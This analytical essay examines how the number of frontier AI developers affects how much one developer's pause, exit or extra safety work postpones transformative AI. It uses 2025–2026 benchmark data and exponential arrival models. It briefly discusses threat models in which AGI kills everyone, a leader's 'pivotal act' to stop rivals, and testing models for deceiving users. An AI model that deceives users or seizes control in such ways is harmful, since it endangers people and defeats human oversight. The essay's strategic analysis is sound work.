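# How the number of frontier AI developers affects the value of delay or extra safety work at one of them

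## The argument and the terms it uses

A small number of organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some researchers fear that later models could cause a catastrophe. Someone who shares that fear may try to persuade one of these organisations to wait or to do more safety work. The value of this depends partly on how many others are close behind. If only a few organisations could build very powerful AI in the coming years, delaying one might change when that AI arrives, and perhaps how safely. If dozens could, delaying one might hardly change the date, because another would get there at about the same time.

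The argument for persuading a single organisation came up in the discussion of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, gave his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. He claimed that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the hardware is everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He expected that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought that if all the powerful organisations held back together, they would delay the deadline but not remove it.

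One reader argued, roughly, that few organisations are in the lead, and that any one organisation may need far longer than expected to reach AGI because the field has overlooked simple and important ideas for decades. The reader concluded that persuading one of the leading organisations to slow down or take more care can have large effects, and might gain years.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's claim about five followers within two years concerns what happens after the first AGI, while the reply concerns when the first AGI arrives. Both could be right: the first AGI could come three years later than it otherwise would, and five more could still follow within two years of it. The positions do conflict over what happens if only the leader waits, because the followers may be so close behind that waiting achieves little. The estimates of how close they would be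 are guesses, given without supporting data. *AGI Ruin* has a follower catching up after six months in most places, after a year or two in others, and after three years once. LGS, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, expected a second team within a year or two of the first.

### Terms

The examples in the table are illustrations. Alder and Birch are invented, and so are all the dates.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
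|---|---|---|
| Developer | An organisation, company or state project, that trains its own most capable AI models | Alder trains its own models. A firm that pays to use Alder's model on a help desk is a customer, not a developer. |
| Frontier | The level of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not | Alder's best model has never left its own servers, and it still sets the frontier. |
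| Transformative AI | AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution | AI that could do most of the world's scientific and engineering work would qualify. A better translation program would not. |
| First arrival | The date on which the first developer reaches transformative AI | Alder gets there in January 2032 and Birch in July 2032, so first arrival is January 2032. |
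| Lead | The time between one developer's arrival at a capability and the next developer's | Alder's lead over Birch is six months. |
| Delay | The time by which a developer postpones its own arrival | Alder puts off its arrival by a year, to January 2033. |
| Exit | A delay without end: the developer stops for good | Alder shuts down its training programme and never reopens it. |
| Safety effort | The staff, computing power and time that a developer spends on making its systems safe | Alder assigns a tenth of its chips to testing whether its models deceive their users. |
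| Right tail | The part of a probability distribution that covers late dates; it is long when dates far beyond the middle estimate keep a real probability | Alder has even odds of arriving by 2032, and still one chance in ten of not arriving before 2050. |

Delay and first arrival are easy to run together, and much of the dispute turns on keeping them apart. When Alder waits a year, Birch arrives first, in July 2032, and first arrival has moved by only six months. In symbols, if the developers' arrival dates are $T_1, \dots, T_n$, first arrival is

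$$\min(T_1, \dots, T_n).$$

If developer 1 delays by $d$, its date changes from $T_1$ to $T_1 + d$ and, provided no other developer reacts, the other dates stay the same. The minimum then moves later by between zero and $d$. It doesn't move if another developer was going to be first anyway, and it moves by the full $d$ only if no other developer arrives before $T_1 + d$.

Yudkowsky's milestone, the ability to destroy the world, is narrower than transformative AI. An AI system could transform the economy without that ability, so his figures do not directly apply to first arrival as the table defines it.

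### Five premises

Spelled out, the reply rests on five premises, of which it states only some:

1. Few developers are near the frontier.
2. Each developer's arrival date is very uncertain, with a long right tail.
3. The dates are largely independent: news that one developer will be early is little evidence about when the others will arrive.
4. The other developers do not cancel the effect by their response.
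5. Extra time, or extra safety effort, lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky largely accepts the premise that there are few developers, at least at the start. *AGI Ruin* describes one leading developer with about half a dozen others behind it. He argues that the number grows as weaker developers with a smaller share of the world's computing power become able to do what only the leader could do before.

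The case for the long right tail rests on the history of missed ideas, and the post contains a good example, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. An artificial neural network passes numbers through many layers, each of which transforms them with a simple function. For the first decades of the field, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. Where the curve is flat, the signal used to adjust the network shrinks, and after many such layers little of it remains. ReLU largely avoids this by returning the input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Simple as this function is, researchers took decades to find, check and adopt it. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network, has a similar history, as do sensible rules for setting the connections before training starts. If current methods need another idea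 of this sort to reach transformative AI, a developer could spend heavily for many years without getting there. The history establishes that such gaps occur, but not whether one lies ahead.

Yudkowsky's own point about ReLU concerned alignment, the problem of building AI that does what people intend. He supposed that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let researchers build an aligned superintelligence in perhaps six months, and that without it they will be working with the equivalent of sigmoids. The missing idea may therefore just as well be a safety idea, and safety might come late for the same reason that first arrival might. A year of delay would give researchers a year's chance of finding that idea, which is worth something, though less than a year of steady progress towards a known solution.

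Missed ideas also fit poorly with the premise of independence. An idea that nobody has had is missing for every developer, and once somebody publishes it every developer has it, so all the right tails lengthen together. One developer's delay matters only if there is a good chance that the others are well behind when that developer would have arrived. So the argument needs wide gaps between the dates, and independence combined with great uncertainty about each date is the natural way to get them. A developer can open such a gap by keeping its discoveries to itself, but open publication tends to close it, and in 2022 Yudkowsky described algorithms that researchers constantly improve and publish. Independence looks like the most fragile of the five premises, at least for a field that shares its methods freely.

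Rivals could cancel the effect by hiring the staff who leave, taking over the customers, or working faster once they have a chance to be first. But their response can also add to the effect. Vika, another commenter under Yudkowsky's post, thought that an agreement not to build AGI, at least among Western developers, was difficult but feasible, especially after a warning shot (an accident alarming enough to change minds). She argued that a single developer that decided against building AGI could help bring about such an agreement by producing convincing demonstrations of AI misbehaviour to show the others. If she is right, counting only the months by which that developer moves first arrival would understate what its decision achieves.

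Even some people who would welcome extra time doubted that it lowers the risk. In the discussion of *AGI Ruin*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, responded to a scenario in which powerful AI turns out too erratic to use for a while. He said a few extra years of chaos would not help unless people spent them working out how to build AI robustly. A commenter called Vaniver favoured slowing hardware progress but admitted being confused about what to do without a plan for using the extra years to make progress on alignment. Vaniver also reported a common view that alignment research gets easier as AI gets more capable, which would make a month shortly before powerful AI first arrives worth more than a month long before it.

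Yudkowsky objects that the time limit is only half of the difficulty. He argues that the first attempt with a dangerously capable system also has to succeed, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. More time eases the time limit and may allow more experiments on weaker systems first, but it does not allow a second attempt.

### What the delay claim and the safety claim each need

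The reply treated two claims as one. The delay claim is that if one developer postpones its own arrival, first arrival happens later by a worthwhile amount. The safety claim is that if one developer puts more effort into safety, the overall risk of catastrophe falls noticeably.

The delay claim depends on the first four premises: there are few developers, their dates are uncertain with long right tails, those dates are largely independent, and no response cancels the delay. The claim is only about dates, so it could be true even if the extra time were useless. It becomes a reason to want the delay only if the fifth premise, that time lowers the risk, also holds.

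The safety claim does not depend on the long right tails or on independence. Suppose everyone knew that Alder would arrive in January 2032 and Birch one month later. A delay at Alder could then postpone the first arrival by at most a month. Safety effort at Alder would still apply directly to the first system to arrive, and would if anything be easier to target, because everyone would know which developer to persuade. The safety claim does require that there are few developers, that rivals do not undo the gain by cutting their own safety effort, and that safety effort works.

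The number of developers is a poor guide here, because a developer with almost no chance of arriving first has little to contribute, however few competitors it has. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post weighted AGI development teams by their probability of success and estimated that about 15% would destroy the world more or less immediately, adding that a figure of 90% or higher was not crazy either. These numbers are one person's judgement, but the weighting is sound, because one reckless team with a large chance of arriving first can matter more than ten with almost none.

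The safety claim also assumes that the first developer's system matters more than the ones that follow. Yudkowsky denies that a safe first system is enough. In *AGI Ruin* he says that a sponge is perfectly safe too, but building one would not stop Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless follower, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the leader must use its AGI for a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. Vika agrees that the period of acute danger has to end somehow but mostly rejects the pivotal-act framing. If Yudkowsky is right, the leading developer's care protects the world only until others catch up, unless the developer uses its lead to make the followers safe or to stop them.

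### Three things a persuader might obtain

"Slow down or take more care" covers requests that a developer would receive very differently, and that work on the risk by different routes.

A pause of fixed length is the most modest of them. If Alder agreed to train no larger model for six months, first arrival would move back by at most six months, and probably by less even if Birch is far behind, because Alder's researchers would keep having ideas and its new chips would keep arriving during the pause. Even a short delay may matter, though. Bensinger, in the discussion under *AGI Ruin*, expected that the first aligned AGI systems, if there are any, will be only barely aligned, and that needing six more months of work could turn a success into a failure. On that view, a few months of delay would be well worth having.

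An exit has no such ceiling. If Alder was going to be first, its exit moves first arrival to whenever the next developer gets there, which could be next month or in twenty years. The long right tail matters most here, because the gain is large only if every other developer turns out to be slow. But an exit also removes Alder's own care. If Alder was more cautious than Birch, first arrival comes later but is more likely to be careless, and Alder has to weigh these two effects against each other. After exiting, Alder could still study other developers' models and publish the kind of demonstration that Vika had in mind.

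In a shift of resources to safety, Alder still intends to be the first to build transformative AI, but it moves staff and chips from making its models more capable to making them safe. It may get there slightly later as a result. Most of the benefit, if there is one, comes from the AI that Alder builds, so it depends on Alder being first or close to it. For a developer that is already more careful than its rivals, this request therefore conflicts with a request to exit, because the shift is worth most if Alder stays in front, and an exit would put another developer first.

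## Which developers count as near the frontier

How many developers count as near the frontier depends on how long a given developer would hold back. A six-month pause achieves little if another developer catches up during those six months, and an exit achieves little if another catches up soon afterwards.

Suppose a persuader asks developer 1 to delay by $d$. Another developer, $j$, can spoil the effect by arriving before developer 1 would have arrived anyway, or by arriving in the gap before developer 1 returns. A single condition covers both cases: count developer $j$ if there is a real chance that

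$$T_j < T_1 + d.$$

The threshold for a "real" chance is a judgement call, but one in twenty would be sensible. Because $d$ appears in the condition, more developers count when the delay is longer. Suppose Alder is due in January 2032, Birch in July 2032, and an invented third developer, Cedar, in January 2034. If Alder waits three months, no rival counts. If it waits a year, Birch counts, and if it waits three years, so does Cedar. If Alder exits, every developer that would ever get there counts, although the earliest of them determines the date. When the request is for safety effort that takes no extra time, $d$ is zero and only developers that might beat Alder count.

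### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is a head count, which can range from three to more than twenty depending on where one draws the line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has scored models from more than twenty organisations since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document on how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. But a company can write such a document without being near the frontier. Only three developers have held the top score on Epoch's index since GPT-4 came out in March 2023: OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

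Shares of computing power are a better but still rough guide to what a developer could do next, because more capable models have usually taken more computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4. That is more than seven times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek came within a point of GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the computing power. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so these ratios could be far off.

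These shares also go out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's additions exceed all the capacity installed before it, and a company that buys heavily could go from a minor holder to a major one within a year.

The argument really needs each developer's share of the chance of arriving first. Nobody can measure this, so it has to be a forecast based on leads, money, staff and chips. Once someone has made the forecast, a standard formula turns the shares $s_i$ into an "effective number" of developers:

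$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If $n$ developers have equal shares, the effective number is $n$. If three developers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, it is $1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04)$, or about 2.6. Adding small developers hardly changes it. If the third developer's share fell to 10 percent and nine new developers split the other 10 percent evenly, there would be twelve developers, but the effective number would be only about 2.8.

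The effective number depends only on each developer's chance of arriving first, but the effect of a delay also depends on the gaps between their arrival dates. Suppose everyone knew that Alder would arrive in January 2032 and Birch in July. Alder would be certain to arrive first, so the effective number would be exactly one, the same as if Alder had no competitors. But if Alder delayed by a year, Birch would arrive first, and the delay would postpone the first arrival by only six months.

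### Who was ahead in late 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Google was not far behind: *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart 2026) gave its Gemini 4 Argon 166, and described Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as then tied for first.

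The order may already have changed again. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. All three leading developers released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 ranked first on a separate index by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

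In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the lead passed from one developer to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI then regained it with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic took it back with Fable 5.2, bringing the total to eleven. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts twelve. The difference may come from a tie or near-tie, since some of these changes were decided by less than one point.

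Models rarely lead for long. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

That median is for models, but a persuader deals with developers, and OpenAI often replaced its own leading model with a newer one. Going by the release dates in Epoch's September table, OpenAI led for about 94% of the days between September 2024 and June 2026, and Google led for two spells of about two and three weeks. It would be a mistake to treat those shares of time as each developer's chance of arriving first, which would give an effective number of 1.1. A developer can lead on most days and still be only weeks ahead, and Anthropic led for part of the time after June 2026.

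Epoch's trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year on the index, so the 5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra corresponds to about four months, and the 8-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon to about seven. The seven-month figure probably overstates how far behind Google was, because Argon was no longer its newest model by then.

### How far behind the others are

The table shows the gaps more directly, by listing when each developer reached the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and scores 150 by definition. It uses Epoch's September scores, rounded to whole points.

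| Developer | Country | First model at GPT-5's level | Release | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | US | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 3.6 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 6.4 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
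| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 11.8 |

If OpenAI had reached this level later and everyone else's dates had stayed the same, no other developer would have reached it during a three-month delay. Two would have reached it during a six-month delay, six during a nine-month delay, and all nine during a one-year delay. The number of relevant rivals therefore depends on the length of the delay requested.

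Without GPT-5, the other dates might well have been later, because some followers may have learned from it once it was public. The table also concerns a level that many developers have now passed, and the gaps between developers could widen or shrink before transformative AI. Still, it is better evidence than the guesses in *AGI Ruin*, where a follower usually needs about six months to catch up and five have done so within two years. At the table's much lower level, the second developer took three and a half months to catch up, and nine reached the level within one year.

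Chinese developers have not led at any point since 2023. Epoch AI found that their best models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Those figures seem to have changed little in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 157, a level that OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been about as close. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months. The two figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps, and the four-month figure is measured from the date when closed models actually reached the same score. Converting points to months can easily give an estimate that is a few months off.

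The gap also depends on the skill. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the risk of catastrophe depends on a specific capability, such as breaking into computer systems, a general index may understate how far behind the followers are.

### What public scores miss

Public scores mostly leave out models that their developers have not released. The best documented case is OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI's table lists as first published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top of the index in that interval. If o3 was as capable in December as it was at release, Google was never ahead that spring.

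A hidden interval of four months is longer than the median time in the lead, so the public ranking of the leaders is weak evidence of the true one. Epoch's table also lists, without scores, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google's AI Co-Mathematician, which the table marks as unreleased. Developers may also restrict a model to selected customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. A state project that never sold anything would not appear in the public ranking at all.

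Even among released models, the ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's September scores put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas an earlier version of the index had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. In both cases the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Epoch refits all the scores together as new results come in, which can shift a model's score even when there is no new data for that model. It also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Since November, Epoch has also published the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which is much less certain than a ranking implies.

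Better tests may not soon settle which developers are near the frontier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A developer would use those capabilities to pull away from its rivals.

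### Companies, countries and suppliers

All of these counts are of companies, which makes sense when trying to persuade a company. Someone trying to persuade the US government should count countries instead. Every model that has led Epoch's index came from the United States, so a rule binding all American developers would slow every leader at once. In the GPT-5 example, the first rival from outside the United States arrived after eight months, compared with three and a half months for the first rival from any country.

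Computing power looks even more concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures do not show which developers own or control the largest clusters, because a data centre's owner may rent it to somebody else, and the renter may change.

The count could also include suppliers on which several developers depend. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that slowing AI is easiest when there is little competition at each stage of the supply chain but no company controls several stages. In its example, one company makes the chips, another writes operating systems, and three others collect data, train base models and fine-tune them. Any of the five could slow the rest down because the others would have nobody else to turn to, though probably none could stop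 progress completely. If a single company controlled the whole chain, any slowdown would depend on that company's caution.

In practice, one company can have several roles in the supply chain. Google competes with Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and has its own AI chips, which Broadcom produces for it. A cautious supplier of other chips would therefore have less influence over Google than over a developer with no chips of its own. Still, when a supplier that several developers cannot replace causes a delay, it delays all of them together, so none overtakes the others in the meantime. Shared suppliers also weaken the assumption that developers are independent, because one chip shortage can delay several at once.

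The number of companies selling AI services is a poor measure of how many developers are near the frontier, because a few companies can develop models that many others host and millions of users direct. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three things that people tend to confuse: who develops the most capable models, who provides them to users, and who decides what they do. According to the post, development is becoming concentrated, services are consolidating somewhat, and control is still widely spread.

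Only the concentration of development, not of distribution, directly affects first arrival. Claude Fable 5.2 is available from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to TecAdmin, but only Anthropic develops it. If Anthropic stopped training new models, the other three would have no new Claude models to offer. The distinction between developers and distributors is less clear for open-weight models, because a company that hosts one can also train it further and, with enough chips and staff, might become a developer itself.

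### A disagreement about "lots of players"

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a "playbook" of ways to reduce the risk from AI, one of which was to build a successful and careful AI company. A commenter objected that such a company puts pressure on the leader to go faster and take less care by staying at the frontier and releasing products. Karnofsky agreed that it would add pressure, but thought the effect was small by default in a setting with "lots of players", where the leader would feel plenty of pressure whatever any one company did.

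The commenter denied that there were many players, saying that almost no developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had released anything at their level and that Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, the commenter argued, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT and then with a plainer GPT-4. The commenter guessed, while admitting the guess was vague, that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, and perhaps more as the effects compounded. The commenter also distrusted arguments that others would have done the same thing anyway, because they tend to rely on too much certainty about what would have happened.

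Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by as many months. He argued that research would have continued in private, and that the companies already active had enough money to go at nearly full speed. The investment that followed ChatGPT would have come at some point before transformative AI anyway. A later release would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which he considered a drawback. He said he had worried more about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and remained ambivalent about the strategy.

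The commenter was right about the public frontier in 2023, and could have made a stronger claim. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 126, Anthropic's Claude 2 at 120 and Google's best model of that spring at 115, so even Anthropic was behind OpenAI. No other developer overtook GPT-4 until February 2024. If OpenAI had delayed by a few months, it would have faced almost no competition from released products.

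But Karnofsky was thinking of transformative AI, which might be many years away, and the list of serious competitors can change in that time. Google, which the commenter had mostly dismissed, reached the top of the index in March 2025, less than two years after the comment. A 2023 list of only the developers at OpenAI's level would have left out Anthropic and Google, two of the three developers that have led since.

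## How far one developer's delay postpones first arrival

Karnofsky and his critic disagreed about how many serious rivals OpenAI had. But the effect of a delay at OpenAI would also have depended on how likely OpenAI was to arrive first and how large its lead would then have been. A short calculation shows how these combine. It assumes that the other developers don't react to the delay, though real rivals may.

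### The general formula

Suppose Alder would arrive at $T_1$ without a delay, and let $M$ be the earliest arrival date among the other developers. First arrival is then $\min(T_1, M)$. If Alder delays by $d$, it becomes $\min(T_1 + d, M)$. The delay doesn't postpone first arrival if $M$ is earlier than $T_1$. It postpones it by Alder's original lead, $M - T_1$, if $M$ is between $T_1$ and $T_1 + d$, and by the full $d$ if $M$ is later than $T_1 + d$.

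It helps to take the delay one day at a time. The day that comes a time $s$ after $T_1$ postpones first arrival only if no other developer has arrived by then, so only if $M > T_1 + s$. Nobody knows the dates in advance, so each day of the delay counts only with some probability. Adding up those probabilities gives the expected movement in first arrival:

$$\int_0^d P(M > T_1 + s)\, ds$$

Suppose Alder will certainly arrive in January 2032 if it does not delay. Birch, its only rival, is equally likely to arrive in January 2031, July 2032 or January 2035. The table shows how many months Alder's delay postpones first arrival.

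| Birch arrives in | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2032 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| January 2035 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The formula gives the same averages. Alder has a two-thirds chance of being first by at least six months, so each of the first six months of delay postpones first arrival by an average of two-thirds of a month. Each of the next thirty postpones it by an average of one-third of a month, because only the 2035 date puts Alder more than six months ahead. After three years of delay, Birch has arrived in every case, so further delay doesn't postpone first arrival.

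A delay that is short compared with the developer's possible leads postpones expected first arrival by roughly the length of the delay times the developer's chance of being first. Each further month adds no more than the month before, and usually less, because the chance that no other developer has arrived yet can only fall. Even if the developer exits, the postponement can't exceed its chance of being first times its expected lead when it is first. For Alder, that limit is two-thirds of 21 months, or 14 months.

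Google took 3.4 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5. If OpenAI were certain to reach transformative AI first, with the next developer 3.4 months behind, a delay at OpenAI could postpone first arrival by at most 3.4 months. If OpenAI had an even chance of being first, and the same lead whenever it was first, the expected postponement would be at most 1.7 months. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows whether leads at transformative AI will resemble those of 2025.

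The formula doesn't require the arrival dates to be independent. It uses only the gap between $M$ and $T_1$, so a shared cause of delay affects the answer only if it changes that gap. A chip shortage that delayed every developer by two years would not change the answer.

### A pause is usually longer than the delay it causes

In the formula, $d$ is the delay in Alder's own arrival, which can be much shorter than the pause Alder announces.

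*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how long a developer takes to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that a developer working at full speed takes 18 months, that its computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, and that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace. If the developer halves the share of its computing power that goes to research throughout this period, from 50 to 25 percent, it takes 22.1 months, only about four months longer.

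The same equations imply that a six-month halt at the start would postpone arrival by only about 2.4 months, because the developer would resume with twice the computing power and most of the work still to do. A six-month halt with three months of work left would postpone it by about 5.2 months, because little work would remain for the extra chips to speed up. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these numbers don't describe any actual developer. But estimating $d$ for a fixed pause requires knowing how fast the developer's resources are growing and how close it is to finishing.

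### Equal developers with a constant chance per year

Calculating numbers from the formula requires an assumption about the arrival dates. The simplest assumption is that the dates are independent and that each developer has the same constant chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not already arrived. Each date then follows an exponential distribution.

Suppose the mean is ten years. A developer that has not yet arrived has about a 9.5% chance of arriving in the next year. From the start, it has a 50% chance of arriving within about seven years and a 10% chance of taking more than 23, so the distribution has the long right tail that the original argument depends on. The distribution is also memoryless, which means that a developer that has worked for five years without arriving still has ten years to go on average.

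The chances of several developers add up. Write $\lambda$ for each developer's rate, here 0.1 a year. With $n$ developers the combined rate is $n\lambda$, so expected first arrival is $10/n$ years away, and each developer has a chance of $1/n$ of being first. If Alder does arrive first, memorylessness means that the $n - 1$ others are no nearer than they were at the start, and the expected wait for the next of them is $10/(n-1)$ years. The chance that Alder is first by more than $s$ is

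$$P(M > T_1 + s) = \frac{1}{n}\, e^{-(n-1)\lambda s}.$$

Putting this into the formula gives the expected effect of a delay $d$ when there are at least two developers:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-(n-1)\lambda d}}{n(n-1)\lambda}$$

The table assumes, for illustration, that each developer's mean time to arrival is ten years, and it gives all times in years. If one developer exits, the exponential term vanishes and the expected first arrival is $10/(n(n-1))$ years later.

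| Developers | Expected first arrival without delay | One developer's chance of being first | Its expected lead when first | A two-year delay adds | An exit adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | no rival | 2.0 | no limit |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 33% | 5 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

With two developers, one exiting permanently postpones first arrival more than five times as much as one delaying by two years. With ten, a two-year delay postpones it by about a month, and an exit by only about a week more. Someone trying to persuade one of ten equal developers therefore has little reason, as far as dates go, to hold out for an exit instead of a two-year delay.

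These averages include cases where a developer's exit causes no delay. When one of five developers exits, there is a four-in-five chance that it was not going to be first, so the date of first arrival does not change. In the remaining cases, first arrival is delayed by two and a half years on average. Someone who thinks a half-year delay is too small to matter might still place a high value on a one-in-five chance of a few years' delay.

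The exponential model probably overstates the delay from one developer's exit, because its leads are long. In the table, the first of ten developers has an expected lead of more than a year, but among the ten developers that reached GPT-5's level, the first had a lead of 3.4 months. If leads at transformative AI are closer to 3.4 months, an exit by a developer with a 10% chance of being first would postpone the expected first arrival by less than two weeks.

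### What to hold fixed when the number of developers changes

As the number of rivals rises down the table, expected first arrival also gets closer, from ten years to one. This rests on the strong assumption that each new developer adds an independent chance of building transformative AI, as if it had its own money, chips and ideas. Someone who already expects transformative AI in about three years, and then learns that ten developers are working on it rather than three, has no obvious reason to shorten that estimate to one year.

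Suppose instead that expected first arrival is three years away however many developers there are. If the developers are equal, each must have a mean arrival time of $3n$ years, and one developer's exit postpones expected first arrival by $3/(n-1)$ years. The table gives the figures for this case in years.

| Developers | Mean for each developer | A two-year delay adds | An exit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
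| 2 | 6 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

With ten developers, an exit now postpones first arrival by four months instead of about six weeks. With two, it postpones it by three years instead of five, because first arrival is closer than in the earlier table. Doubling a large number of developers cuts the effect of an exit to about a quarter if every developer keeps its ten-year mean, but only to about a half if first arrival stays three years away.

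The claim that delay achieves "almost nothing" when there are many developers depends partly on why there are many. If ten developers split a fixed supply of researchers and chips, one leaving removes a tenth of the effort. If each brought its own supply, one leaving still removes a tenth, but the additional developers have also brought first arrival closer, so the exit postpones it by less time. For most purposes it makes more sense to hold first arrival fixed when varying the number of developers, since forecasts usually concern when somebody will build a certain kind of AI, not when a particular company will.

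### Developers with unequal chances

Real developers are not equal, and the exponential model handles this easily. Let each have its own constant rate. A developer's chance of being first is then its share $s$ of the combined rate. If it exits, the combined rate falls by that share, so the expected wait for first arrival grows from $W$ to

$$\frac{W}{1 - s}.$$

An exit by a developer with a 20% share multiplies the expected wait by 1.25. With a 50% share it doubles the wait, and with an 80% share it multiplies it by five. For a delay of length $d$, the expected addition is

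$$\frac{sW}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)d/W}\right).$$

In the invented field of twelve developers with an effective number of about 2.8, the three largest have shares of 50, 30 and 10 percent, and the other nine split the last 10 percent. If expected first arrival is three years away, an exit by the largest developer would postpone it by three years, an exit by the second largest by about 15 months, and an exit by the third largest by four months. An exit by one of the nine smallest would postpone it by about 12 days. If all twelve had equal shares, an exit by any one of them would postpone it by a little over three months.

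The effective number has a simple meaning when the delay is short compared with the leads. Suppose a persuader convinces one developer, chosen at random with probability equal to its share, to delay by $d$. This postpones expected first arrival by $d/N_{\text{eff}}$ on average, whatever the distribution of the dates. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a one-month delay postpones expected first arrival by a little more than eleven days on average.

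If two developers leave, first arrival is delayed by more than the sum of the delays from each leaving alone, because neither remains to arrive in the other's place. If the developers with 50 and 30 percent shares both left, the expected wait would rise by twelve years, from three to fifteen. Losing only the first would add three years, and losing only the second would add 15 months.

The share formula works only if the exponential model holds. If Alder is certain to arrive six months before Birch, setting $s = 1$ gives an infinite wait, though Alder's exit would delay first arrival by only six months. The formula fails here because in the exponential model a developer can be nearly certain of being first only if its rivals are extremely slow, whereas a real developer can have that certainty with a lead of just a few weeks. The general formula handles both cases because it uses the length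 of the leads.

### Where the exponential model comes from

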